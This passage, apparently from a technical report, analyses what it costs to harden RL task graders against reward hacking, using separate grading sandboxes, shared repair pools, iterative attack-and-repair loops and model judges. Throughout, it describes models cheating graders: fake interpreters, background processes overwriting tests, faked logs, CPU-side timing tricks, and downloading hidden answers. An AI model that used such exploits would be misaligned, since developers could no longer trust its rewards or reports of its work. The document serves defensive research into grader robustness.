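per task. *F* is the one-off cost of making the repair. The remaining cost, *m*, covers what each task still needs, such as adapting it to the repaired grader and checking that a model can still solve it.

Suppose an engineer spends 100 hours on the repair at $120 an hour, so *F* is $12,000. Suppose also that each task needs an automatic check that costs about $1, and that one task in ten breaks and takes the engineer an hour to fix, so *m* is about $13.

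| Tasks sharing the repair | *F*/*N* | *m* | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $120 | $13 | $133 |
| 2,000 | $6 | $13 | $19 |

Once about 30 tasks share the repair, it costs less per task than one $420 round of human review. At 2,000 tasks, *m* is two-thirds of the cost, so halving the number of broken tasks would save $6 per task, while halving the engineer's 100 hours would save $3.

The share of tasks that break is the least certain number here. Zeng and colleagues started with 241 exploitable tasks from SETA, the automatically generated set, and moved the tasks' graders to a separate sandbox. They kept the 155 tasks whose reference solutions still passed and that GPT-5.6-Luna could solve. Some of the other 86 were probably too hard for Luna. If the move had broken all 86, and each took an hour to fix, *m* would be about $44.

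### Grading in a separate sandbox

In the simplest setup, the tests run in the same sandbox where the model worked. The model can replace the Python interpreter with a script that reports success, or leave a background process that waits for the test script to appear and overwrites it. A separate grading sandbox starts from a clean copy of the environment and receives only the files that the model was supposed to produce, so it contains neither the fake interpreter nor the background process.

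Some frameworks already include this repair, which removes most of *F*. Harbor (2026), a framework for running agent tasks, added it in May. The task author lists the files to copy and sets one option in the task's configuration file. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), a report on training a coding model, describes a version for code repositories that extracts the model's code changes, applies them in a fresh sandbox and runs the tests there.

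Zeng and colleagues generate the list of files automatically. Their software runs the reference solution in a throwaway sandbox and records which files changed. It filters out temporary files and adds the task's working directory. They deliberately make the first list broad, because a missing file would make the grader reject honest work.

Separate grading adds computing cost to every rollout. If the second sandbox runs for three minutes per rollout at an assumed five cents an hour, 100 rollouts add 25 cents to the cost of a task. Tasks that need a GPU for grading would cost more.

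The repair also limits what a grader can check. According to Harbor, the grader can inspect only the copied files, so a task that asks for a running web server needs another way to show that the server works. Prime Intellect's training software can collect evidence from running services before grading starts. It also limits the copied files to 32 MiB per attempt by default, and the developer has to raise that limit for tasks that produce trained models or disk images.

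### How much separation blocks

The table shows how separation alone affected attacks by Claude Opus 5, before any task-by-task repair. Figures are percentages of attempts before and after separation.

| | Terminal Bench (102 tasks) | KernelBench (53 tasks) | SETA (155 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinted attack success | 69.9 → 30.1 | 93.1 → 3.1 | 90.1 → 62.8 |
| Hinted attack success | 95.4 → 18.3 | 67.9 → 3.8 | 98.7 → 39.1 |
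| Grader-aware attack success | 99.3 → 96.1 | 98.1 → 92.5 | 98.9 → 95.1 |
| Honest solve rate | 93.1 → 94.4 | 98.7 → 100.0 | 95.3 → 96.3 |

Under the assumptions above, the 40-point fall in the unhinted rate on Terminal Bench would cost $133 per task for a set of 100 tasks and $19 per task for a set of 2,000. Separation alone lowered both the unhinted and hinted rates more than repairing tasks one by one without separating them. Zeng and colleagues tried up to 15 rounds of such repairs per task, which cost an average of $1.28 in model fees and left the unhinted rate at 33.3% and the hinted rate at 82.0%.

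The three sets differ in how much of the grader their tasks share. All KernelBench tasks use the same procedure, which compiles the submitted GPU program, compares its output with a reference and measures its speed. Many of the known exploits tamper with the timing, and a second sandbox would not have stopped them because the grader has to run the submitted program to time it. Zeng and colleagues therefore also moved the timing into a separate process, and the KernelBench figures reflect that change. They counted an attack only if it reported at least a tenfold speedup, so the 3.1% excludes smaller cheats.

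Terminal Bench tasks share the code that launches the tests, but each task has its own tests. Separation protects the launch code but doesn't strengthen a weak test. SETA's tests are even weaker. Some accepted made-up reports, or "recovered" files that contained only the marker the test looked for, and such files pass in any sandbox.

The effect also depends on the attacker. Gemini 3.1 Pro's unhinted success on Terminal Bench fell only from 23.2% to 19.9%, perhaps because it had mostly been exploiting the tests themselves. Opus 5's grader-aware success stayed above 90% on all three sets. GPT-5.6-Sol's grader-aware success on Terminal Bench rose from 82.4% to 89.9%.

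None of these starting rates is typical of its source. Models had already exploited the Terminal Bench and SETA tasks, and all three samples exclude tasks that Luna could not solve after separation. That exclusion also helps explain why the honest solve rates are so high.

Grading in a separate sandbox does more to prevent cheating than other common protections. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined 419 cheating episodes from public runs of agent benchmarks and worked out which protections would have made each one impossible. The flaws were of four kinds, which let the model see protected information, change the grader's files, slip undeclared files into grading, or write the reward itself. For each kind, separate grading would have removed the flaw in 82–95% of the affected tasks. Running the model without administrator rights would have removed about half of the first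 two kinds, and blocking network access about 2%.

These percentages describe routes that models had already taken, and a model can look for another route when one is blocked. That may be why Opus 5 still succeeded in 30.1% of its unhinted attempts on Terminal Bench.

### A shared pool of repairs

Developers can plan separation in advance, but they learn of other shared flaws only when an attacker finds them on a particular task. Zhong and colleagues therefore gave the models repairing 100 KernelBench tasks a shared code repository, called a defense pool. When a model fixed an exploit on one task, it added the fix to the pool if the fix wasn't specific to that task. When the pool changed, the models applied the new fixes to the other tasks in place of the next attack. No task could skip two attacks in a row, so the search for exploits continued on every task.

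After 14 rounds, the pool held 171 changes from 45 tasks. The final grader for task 001 contained 15 of these changes, all from 13 other tasks. One change ran the reference program and the submission in separate processes, and others made the timing harder to manipulate and the random test inputs impossible to predict.

Model fees for all the study's experiments came to about $5,000, and the main KernelBench experiments used eight GPUs for about 48 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is about $5,800, or $58 for each of the 100 tasks. Excluding human labor, this is an upper limit on the pool's cost, because the $5,000 also paid for tests of the results and a second set of tasks.

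Zhong and colleagues also ran the repairs without the pool, and with an attacker that could not read the grader's code. They tested each version of task 001's grader with stronger models that had not taken part in the repairs. The figures are percentages of attempts that reported at least a twelvefold speedup.

| Repair setup | Gemini 3.1 Pro, hinted | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unhinted | Claude Opus 4.7, hinted | Claude Opus 4.7, unhinted |
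|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 62 | 76 | 44 | 61 |
| Attacker without grader code, no pool | 52 | 20 | 44 | 61 |
| Attacker without grader code, pool | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Attacker with grader code, no pool | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker with grader code, pool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pool of shared exploits made a large difference when the repair process used an attacker that could not read the grader's code. Without the pool, that attacker stopped finding new exploits on task 001 after two rounds. With it, task 001 also benefited from exploits found on other tasks. An attacker that could read the code found nearly all the exploits without the pool. Giving the attacker access to the code costs almost nothing, so a developer should do that first. The pool may still save money because 100 models would not each have to make the same repair, but the comparison measured only robustness.

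The zeros probably understate how often a model would exploit the repaired graders during training. Zhong and colleagues replayed one set of attacks against every version of the grader, but a model in training could adapt its attacks to the repairs.

The pool also spreads mistakes. Several fixes blocked a standard way of compiling GPU code, and the final grader rejected every honest solution until another model loosened two of the rules. The table's figures for the full setup come from this loosened version. During the run, the model repairing task 001 had corrected the problem, but at the next update it copied the faulty rule back from the pool.

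On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, which share much less code, the pool's benefit was smaller. Gemini 3.1 Pro's unhinted attacks passed the original graders 42.3% of the time, graders repaired without the pool 24.0%, and graders repaired with it 16.9%. The honest solve rates for the same three sets of graders were 79.2%, 72.6% and 64.8%. The pool therefore lowered the attack success rate by about seven points and the honest solve rate by about eight. Each figure comes from roughly 230 attempts, so either difference could be partly chance, but on this evidence the pool isn't worth adding for such varied tasks.

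These repairs did little against attacks on the shared sandbox. One known exploit leaves a background process running to overwrite the test script. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded with it in 87.3% of attempts before the repairs and 72.9% after. Separate grading is the better defense against this exploit because the process never reaches the grader.

In their later study, Zeng and colleagues shared written notes instead of code, and only among KernelBench tasks. Each note describes an exploit, the repair, and any honest solutions that the repair blocks. Notes on rejected repairs are kept as warnings. A model working on another task can copy repairs to the shared code but has to set that task's numerical tolerances itself. This should make it harder for one faulty rule to spread, but they tested the parts of their method separately only on Terminal Bench, so the value of the notes is unknown.

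### Where sharing stops helping

The protection from separate grading depends on which files are copied into the grading sandbox. The conftest.py exploit, for example, is part of the model's patch, so it would work just as well in a fresh sandbox. Narrowing the list of copied files mostly has to be done task by task. When Zeng and colleagues kept the broad first list throughout the later repairs, Opus 5's unhinted success ended at 24.2%, compared with 12.1% when the repairs could also change the list.

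Sometimes the exploit is in a file that the task requires. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in Terminal-Bench 3 that requires a proof in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs automatically. The grader ran in its own sandbox and rebuilt the project from the model's submission. But the submission contained a setting that turned off the final proof check, so the grader accepted an invalid proof.

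Some of these gaps can still be fixed the same way across many tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, rebuilds every program from its source code and runs it without permission to write the reward file or read the expected outputs. An attempt gets no reward if the build fails, if fewer tests run than expected, or if grading takes too long. These three rules prevent a crash from counting as a pass, a flaw that none of the protections Zheng and colleagues examined would have fixed.

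Other gaps need a repair specific to the task. Many software projects publish their official tests, so a model could memorize the expected outputs. *Multi-step SWE* therefore also grades some tasks with altered versions of those tests. It changes the account balances and computation limits in tests for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, for example. Someone who knows the subject well has to make these changes and work out the new correct answers, and that work doesn't carry over to tasks on other subjects.

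### Tasks that no grader change can fix

On some tasks, the grader never receives the evidence that would distinguish honest work from cheating. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a Terminal Bench task that requires the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. Ordinary deletion leaves the same result inside the sandbox, which has no access to the underlying disk. Better tests can't fix this, so the developer would have to rebuild the environment to let the grader examine the disk.

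A similar problem arises when a task restricts how the model may find an answer. In another Terminal-Bench 3 task, the model had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. In one run, it found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Zheng and colleagues point out that the submitted file contained no record of how the model had produced it, so even a perfect comparison with the right answer could not expose the cheating. In another run, the model solved the task from the supplied data and earned the same reward.

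Here the developer can change the environment instead of the grader, for example by blocking access to the repository. If the task needs the open internet, someone has to review the model's actions as well as its output, which adds a cost to every rollout. Otherwise, the developer can drop the restriction from the instruction or discard the task. Discarding it wastes the $840 that building a task cost in the earlier budget, but automatic repair could not have made its grader reliable.

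## Repairing tasks one by one: what each round of work buys

A separate grading sandbox doesn't fix the weak checks inside each task, so those need their own repairs. Language models can do much of this work for a few dollars per task in fees. Zeng and colleagues tested their Terminal Bench graders at several stages of repair, and the results give a cost curve.

### One round of attack and repair

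Each round has three stages.

1. A model tries to earn the reward without doing the task. It can read the grader's code and gets up to three attempts. If one succeeds, a model judge checks that it was a cheat and not an honest solution.
2. Another model studies the exploit and changes the grader, the environment or the list of files that reach the grading sandbox.
3. Three checks protect honest solutions. A model reviews the change and rejects it if it weakens a test or alters what the task requires. Software replays honest solutions from earlier attempts, all of which must still pass. Finally, a model that has seen neither the grader nor the reference solution has to solve the task.

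If a check fails, the repairing model gets the reason and tries again. Each accepted repair becomes the next target. The loop runs for at most 15 rounds and usually ends early if all three attacks in a round fail.

One SETA task took four repairs. It asks for a program that manages other processes, called workers, and forces any unresponsive worker to stop. The attacker first faked the log messages that report a shutdown, so the repairing model made the grader watch the actual processes. The attacker then rewrote the unresponsive worker to stop by itself, and after the next repair it launched impostor processes with the expected names. Its fourth exploit generated lookalike worker scripts, and the repairing model responded by preventing the program from modifying the original scripts. The next three attacks failed. Before the repairs, Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that made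 them, beat the grader in all three of its grader-aware attempts. After the repairs, it failed in all three but could still solve the task honestly.

### The gain from each round

The table shows Opus 5's results on the 102 Terminal Bench tasks, as percentages of 306 attempts. Round 0 is the separate sandbox without further repair.

| After round | Unhinted attack success | Hinted attack success | Grader-aware attack success | Honest solve rate |
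|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 | 92.8 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 | 91.8 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 67.0 | 91.5 |
| 15 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 | 91.2 |

Dividing each drop by the number of rounds gives the average gain per round, in percentage points.

| Rounds | Drop in unhinted success per round | Drop in grader-aware success per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
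| 3–5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6–10 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 11–15 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The unhinted curve is nearly flat after round 5. It fell by three attempts out of 306 over the last ten rounds, which could be chance. The number of tasks on which at least one unhinted attack succeeded fell from 48 to 20 in the first five rounds, and then only to 18.

The grader-aware rate fell by another 9.8 points after round 5, with rounds 11 to 15 reducing it about two-thirds as much as rounds 6 to 10. If each further block of five rounds reduced the rate two-thirds as much as the one before, it would level off at about 55%. Two blocks are weak evidence for this forecast, but they give no reason to expect that more rounds with the same models would bring the rate close to zero.

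The two curves probably differ because an attacker who can't see the grader's code tries a limited range of tricks, most of which the early repairs block. Later repairs mostly stop exploits that are hard to find without reading the grader. Those repairs are still useful if a model in training can discover the same exploits by trial and error.

Zeng and colleagues don't break down the average fee of $1.45 per task by round. If every round cost the same, about 10 cents, then lowering the unhinted rate by one point cost about 2 cents per task in the first two rounds and about a dollar in the last ten. Lowering the grader-aware rate by one point went from about 1 cent to 10 cents. These estimates overstate the price of late rounds, because the loop had already ended on some tasks.

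Even a dollar per point is little compared with the $420 assumed earlier for one round of human review and revision. The total would stay below $5 if the unmetered calls tripled the fees. A developer therefore has little financial reason to stop at round 5. Further rounds can also reject honest solutions, but the honest solve rate fell by only 0.6 points after round 5.

### One repair after a batch of attacks

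Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting attacks before making any repairs. A model attacked each task until it had 15 successful exploits or had made 45 attempts, and the repairing model then made a single repair against all the exploits. The table compares this with repeated rounds. The attack and honest solve rates are again percentages of Opus 5's attempts.

| | Model fees per task | Unhinted | Hinted | Grader-aware | Honest solve rate |
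|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sandbox only | – | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| One repair | $0.24 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 | 93.8 |
| One repair, without checks on honest solutions | $0.24 | 18.6 | 8.8 | 72.5 | 83.0 |
| Up to 15 rounds, attacker cannot read the grader | $0.54 | 25.8 | 15.7 | 91.2 | 93.8 |
| Up to 15 rounds, attacker can read the grader | $1.45 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 | 91.2 |

The $0.24 is a single figure for both versions of the one-off repair. With the checks in place, the one-off repair lowered the unhinted rate by 5.6 points, or about 23 points per dollar, compared with 12 points per dollar for the full loop. But the full loop's first two rounds left all three attack rates lower than the one-off repair did, and at 10 cents per round they would have cost about 20 cents. Zeng and colleagues caution that the one-off and repeated repairs used different amounts of compute,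 so repetition may not explain the whole gap between the final results.

One reason to repeat the attacks is that a repair adds code with new weaknesses. On a task about fixing Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, both methods added tests to the grader. These tests compared results using a function from the Python library NumPy, and the submitted code could replace that function with one that did nothing. The batch of attacks missed this weakness because it targeted the unrepaired grader. In the repeated loop, the attacker found the weakness and the repairing model removed it. All three grader-aware attacks by Opus 5 then failed, while all three succeeded against the one-off repair.

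The fourth row shows that repetition helps little when the attacker can't read the grader. That loop cost more than twice as much as the one-off repair, and it protected about as well against unhinted attacks but much less well against grader-aware ones. An attacker that can read the code finds more exploits, and repairing them probably explains most of the difference between $0.54 and $1.45.

### Repairs that reject honest work

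The three checks on honest solutions matter more than any other choice in the loop's design, except perhaps the separate sandbox. Without them, the honest solve rate fell by 20 points, and the drop came almost at once, with the rate already at 74.8% after two rounds. Attack success ended only about five points lower than with the checks.

Most of the damage fell on a minority of tasks. Opus 5 failed all three honest attempts on 27 of the 102 tasks, compared with 2 when the checks were in place. The 25 extra tasks had become nearly useless for training. At the earlier budget's $840 per task, they would cost $21,000 to build, or about $206 for each of the 102 tasks. A developer who notices the problem can restore the old graders, but noticing it requires the honest attempts at every task that the checks provide.

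Skipping the checks did not even save fees.

| Checks on each repair | Model fees per task | Unhinted | Grader-aware | Honest solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $1.45 | 12.1 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| No replay of earlier solutions | $0.95 | 9.5 | 65.7 | 87.6 |
| No fresh attempt by another model | $0.80 | 9.8 | 73.2 | 91.5 |
| No review of the change | $0.92 | 13.7 | 66.3 | 93.5 |
| None | $2.08 | 7.5 | 57.5 | 71.2 |

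Zeng and colleagues don't explain why the loop without checks cost the most. It may have kept finding things to repair because it accepted almost any change, but the fees also include reruns and failed runs, so the comparison is rough. Dropping a single check saved 50 to 65 cents per task. Only dropping the replay clearly lowered the honest solve rate, so the checks seem to overlap.

The fresh attempt can still catch problems that a replay misses. On an image-classifier task, a repair narrowed the list of files that reached the grading sandbox. All 11 stored solutions still passed, but a model then solved the task in a new way that needed a file no longer on the list, and its solution failed. The repairing model put the file back and kept its new defenses.

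In the KernelBench run where repairs blocked a standard way of compiling GPU code, Zhong and colleagues had checked the repairs against only one reference solution, which didn't compile its code that way. On the task they examined, the graders from rounds 5, 8 and 13 rejected every honest solution by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The round 11 grader accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions and 22% of Opus's. Opus's solutions often set up their own connection to a GPU library, which worked only within a single thread, but the grader ran each timing trial in a new thread.

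Loosening the final grader took one extra model call and one example of a rejected honest solution. The honest solve rate rose from zero to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, and the attack success rates stayed at zero.

On the round 5 grader, however, the same loosening raised Gemini's unhinted attack success from 0% to 61%, not far below the 76% before any repairs. The strict version had stopped those attacks with rules that also rejected honest solutions. A developer should therefore ignore an attack success rate until the grader accepts honest solutions again.

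On Terminal Bench, Zhong and colleagues accepted a repair only after a model had solved the repaired task once. The honest solve rate still fell by 11 points in the main run, and unhinted resistance rose by about two points for each point lost. The later loop with three checks gained almost six points of resistance per point lost, but it used different models and tasks and started from graders that were already in a separate sandbox.

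One over-strict repair was to a task about debugging logistic regression, a common statistical method. Attackers had faked the signal that the program had finished fitting the regression. The repairing model added a check that compared the program's gradients with a reference, but the check also rejected honest solutions that added regularization, a standard way to prevent overfitting.

However, Zeng and colleagues count an honest attempt as solved if it earns the reward, without checking whether the work is right. Some of the lost honest solves may therefore have contained bugs that the old graders missed and the stricter ones caught.

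Over-strict repairs that pass all the checks can still show up during training, as tasks that no attempt solves. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers training on code repositories, describes model judges that examine groups of failed attempts to find the reason, which may be a hard task, missing requirements, a broken environment or a faulty grader. Catching an error at this stage costs more than catching it before training, because the developer has already paid for the rollouts.

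### Repairs that only look finished

A repair also has to block the exploit, and a model's opinion is poor evidence that it does. Rajan tried to repair 11 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks from his audit, but three turned out to be false alarms, leaving eight exploitable tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests meant to fail on the known exploits. In the main version of the repair loop, software discarded any test that the reference fix failed, and a model judge then decided whether each remaining test would block its exploit.

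The software discarded most of them. The reference fix failed 65 of the 105 tests that ran properly on it, which is the 61.9% cited earlier. Rajan examined six bad tests from a version without this filter and found an ordinary mistake in each, such as importing a module the wrong way or expecting the opposite of a function's documented behavior.

In June 2026, Rajan reported that the loop had repaired 9 of the 11 tasks, a count that relied on the judge. For the November revision, he ran every judged test against the exploit it was supposed to block. Without the filter, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of the eight exploitable tasks were repaired, but only one was. With the filter, the verdicts implied that five were repaired, but only two were. None of the four versions repaired more than two tasks.

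A bug in Rajan's software contributed to this result. The runs with the filter targeted 20 exploits, 19 of which differed from the patches that had actually passed the tests, so these runs understate what the method could achieve. Still, even with the filter on, the judge model was often wrong when it judged that a test blocked an exploit. Running the test could settle the question in 42 of these cases, and the model's verdict was right in only 26 of them.

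Each version cost $2.13 to $5.57 in fees for all 11 tasks, which is 19 to 51 cents per task and $1.07 to $5.57 per confirmed repair. Running the test on both the reference fix and the exploit takes a little computing time and gives a result instead of the judge's guess.

The method worked much better once Rajan did this for every repair. He had found 324 wrong fixes that earned a reward in one model's training data, and for 290 of them the software produced a test that the reference fix passed and the wrong fix failed. But each test only has to stop one known wrong fix, which is much easier than stopping an attacker that adapts to the repair.

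These tests also have the same weakness as the KernelBench run, because a single reference solution decides whether a test is fair. On eight programming tasks from DeepSWE, Rajan ran the new tests on all 437 patches that had passed the old ones. The new tests rejected 31, including 12 he had already confirmed were wrong. Nobody reviewed the other 19, so up to 4.5% of the 425 patches not confirmed wrong could be correct work that the new tests reject.

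### What the loop leaves for people

The same loop protected some sets more than others. The table shows Opus 5's results before and after the repair rounds, all with the grader already in a separate sandbox.

| | Terminal Bench | KernelBench | SETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinted attack success | 30.1 → 12.1 | 3.1 → 0.0 | 62.8 → 35.1 |
| Grader-aware attack success | 96.1 → 63.1 | 92.5 → 81.1 | 95.1 → 74.2 |
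| Honest solve rate | 94.4 → 91.2 | 100.0 → 98.1 | 96.3 → 90.3 |
| Model fees per task | $1.45 | $4.42 | $1.65 |

Repairing KernelBench cost three times as much per task as repairing Terminal Bench, partly because a different model made the repairs. The success rate of grader-aware attacks fell by only a third as many points. The shared repairs had already stopped nearly all unhinted attacks, so the extra money mostly protects against a model that learns how the grader works. On SETA, more than a third of unhinted attacks still succeeded at the end of the repairs.

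A grader can still be exploitable after the repair loop stops. On a KernelBench task about averaging a large array, the loop made five repairs and stopped because three attacks in a row had failed. Opus 5 then found that it could do the calculation on the CPU and send only tiny operations to the GPU, because the grader timed only the GPU work.

Across the three sets, unhinted attacks by Opus 5 originally succeeded on 295 tasks. After separation and repair, 201 of these withstood three attempts each, and 94 did not. Finding out which tasks are still exploitable can cost more than repairing them. At the earlier average of $1.12 per attempt, three attacks per task cost $3.36, and three honest attempts cost another $3.36.

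On Terminal Bench, 18 of the 102 tasks were still exploitable in the unhinted setting. One $420 round of human review and revision on each would cost $7,560, or about $74 per task across the whole set. Replacing them with new tasks at $1,440 each would cost about $254 per task across the set. Either way, dealing with the tasks that the models failed to repair would cost far more than the 15 rounds of automatic work on all 102.

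It is unclear how many of the 18 a round of human work would fix. According to Rajan, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in an earlier version of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks. They spent about 50 minutes on each of the 480, which comes to $101 at $120 an hour. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the revised set and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack each one twice, once with the tests visible and once without. It found exploits on 23 of them. He gives no comparable figure from before the repair, so the cost per point of resistance can't be calculated.

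## What robust grading with model judges costs in compute

Automatic repair needs a grader whose code a model can rewrite and test. Code can't tell whether medical advice is sound or whether a research summary misses the main point, so developers grade such tasks with a model judge and a rubric. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A stronger judge or a panel of judges is usually harder to fool, but it costs more on every rollout.

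### The price of one grading

Providers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word, and writing a token costs several times as much as reading one. Over a whole run, the judge's cost for one task is

(attempts per group × reuses) × (tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price) × number of judges

where "reuses" is the number of times the task comes up during training. The first bracket is the *k* of the general cost formula, and the rest is *g*.

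In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data and graders, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. They capped its responses at 2,000 tokens and used rubrics with about 26 criteria each. Their judge read the question, the response and the whole rubric in one call, then wrote a short explanation and a verdict for every criterion. Such a call uses roughly 4,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

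List prices change often, so the table uses assumed prices. The small judge costs $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, and the large one costs $3 and $15. With 64 attempts per group and 5 reuses, each task needs 320 gradings.

| | Small judge | Large judge |
|---|---|---|
| One grading | $0.0012 | $0.027 |
| One task, 320 gradings | $0.38 | $8.64 |
| One task, three judges of this kind | $1.15 | $25.92 |
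| One task, if the judge must read a 200,000-token record of the attempt | $9.79 | $197 |

Even the large judge looks cheap for short answers compared with the $1,440 it takes to build a task by hand, but not for long agent tasks. At the earlier average of $1.12 per attempt, the 320 attempts would cost $358, and having one large judge read the full records would add more than half that amount.

How the developer calls the judge can affect cost as much as the choice of judge. Grading each of the 26 criteria in a separate call means reading the response 26 times, which raises the large judge's cost from $8.64 to about $86 per task unless the provider discounts repeated text. Mahmoud and colleagues found that grading criteria separately on medical questions changed the judges' agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 points. A judge that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and verdicts instead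 of 1,000 costs about $28 per task.

Judges also slow down training. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), also from Scale AI, point out in *Who Grades the Graders?* that each training step has to wait for the judge.

The medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues had 12,519 questions, with 16 attempts per question in each of five passes, or about a million gradings. At the assumed prices, grading would cost $1,200 with the small judge and $27,000 with the large one. The training itself used 16 GPUs for about a day and a half, or about $1,150 at $2 per GPU-hour. The small judge would therefore roughly double the compute bill, and the large one would cost over 20 times as much as the training.

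### How accurate a judge has to be

The easiest work for a model judge is comparing a response with a reference answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,000 such responses, half of them correct, each checked by at least two people. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the study's training runs, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the model worse than it had been at the start, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

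These two figures match the scores of two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B (81.1%) and Qwen3-4B (92.0%). Both need little compute, so replacing a harmful judge with a useful one may add very little here.

When half of the responses are right, J equals twice the accuracy minus one, which gives 0.62 for the weaker judge and 0.84 for the stronger one. Random errors from a judge with a J of 0.62 should slow training without reversing it. The weaker judge's errors were therefore probably not random, and the model may have learned to trigger them.

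Yan and colleagues also built a harder set from 1,000 responses on which five general-purpose models had split three to two. All figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rule-based, no model) | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 | 72.4 |
| CompassVerifier-3B (trained for grading) | 90.0 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8 | 70.6 |
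| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.9 | 87.9 |

A judge's size, and therefore its price, is a poor predictor of its accuracy on difficult cases. Of the hard responses, 709 were wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o barely beats that, and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model falls just short of it. A 3-billion-parameter model trained specifically for grading does much better than either. Three of the five models used to select the hard set were from the Qwen family, which probably lowers the scores of other Qwen models, but this does not explain GPT-4o's low score.

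A 4B judge is not always enough. Gupta and Joshi report that when Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a model judge, the best score during training was 0.704 with a 4B judge and 0.871 with a 30B judge.

### Small checkers added to a rule-based one

The small judge mentioned earlier, which reviews only what a rule-based checker rejects, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per step by 6%. It can only turn rejections into acceptances.

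*TinyV* (2025) fine-tunes a 1.5B model on 159,000 examples to determine whether an answer rejected by a rule-based checker was correct. The model outputs only "True" or "False", because a version that reasoned first was too slow for training. Without this model, the rule-based checker wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts on average. Early in training, the checker found no correct attempt on half of the problems, while a larger model judge found none on 35%. On the remaining 15% of problems, the model being trained produced correct answers but learned nothing from them.

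With the added checker, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 10 points on a benchmark the researchers built from hard-to-check answers, but changed by an average of only 0.2 points across the three other benchmarks. For the math-tuned version of the model, the corresponding gains were 6.4 and 1.6 points. The checker is therefore worth running mainly for tasks whose answers come in many forms.

Other checkers gave similar or smaller gains. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, the grading model xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based math-verify, but training with it added only 0.8 points. Another combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points but lengthened training by 25.7%. On a run that costs $1,000 in compute, that is $257 for about the same average gain that *TinyV* reports for $60, though the two used different benchmarks. The survey also notes that nobody has reported the *TinyV*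 checker's false-positive rate. Since the checker can overturn a rejection, any answer that fools it earns the reward.

### A cheap judge and a strong one in rubric training

Rubric grading is harder for a judge because there is no reference answer to compare with. Mahmoud and colleagues chose judges for their experiment by comparing candidates' verdicts with the majority vote of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows wrong verdicts as a percentage of all verdicts on single criteria.

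| Judge | Medical, wrongly credited | Medical, wrongly denied | Science, wrongly credited | Science, wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

The formula for J uses the share of unmet criteria that the judge credits and the share of met criteria that it denies, so these percentages can't be used in it directly. If half of the criteria are unmet, both rates are twice the figures in the table, and J for the medical questions is 0.66 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.84 with GPT-OSS-120B.

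Mahmoud and colleagues trained with these two judges and kept everything else the same. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit but all three frontier models rejected. Because all three had to agree, the count is probably too low.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new criteria that were wrongly credited rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Under GPT-4o-mini, the 14B and 32B trained models showed the same rise as the 7B model, so training a more capable model did not prevent it.

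The effect also appeared on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, which neither run had trained on. Under the cheap judge, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level. The published figures imply a starting score of about 0.23, so stopping the cheap judge's run at its peak gives about 70% of the strong judge's gain with less than half of the gradings. Knowing when to stop is difficult, because the reward from the cheap judge was still rising at the end.

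Developers can find that moment in two ways. One is to have the three frontier models grade 300 test responses every 25 steps. Over the whole run, this takes about 17,000 gradings and costs about $460 at the large judge's assumed price, which is under 2% of the cost of using a large judge on every rollout. The other way needs no judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in view, and the developer measures how much less probable the same responses are for the model when it can't see the rubric. This gap narrows while the model is learning what good answers contain. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the frontier models gave their highest score.

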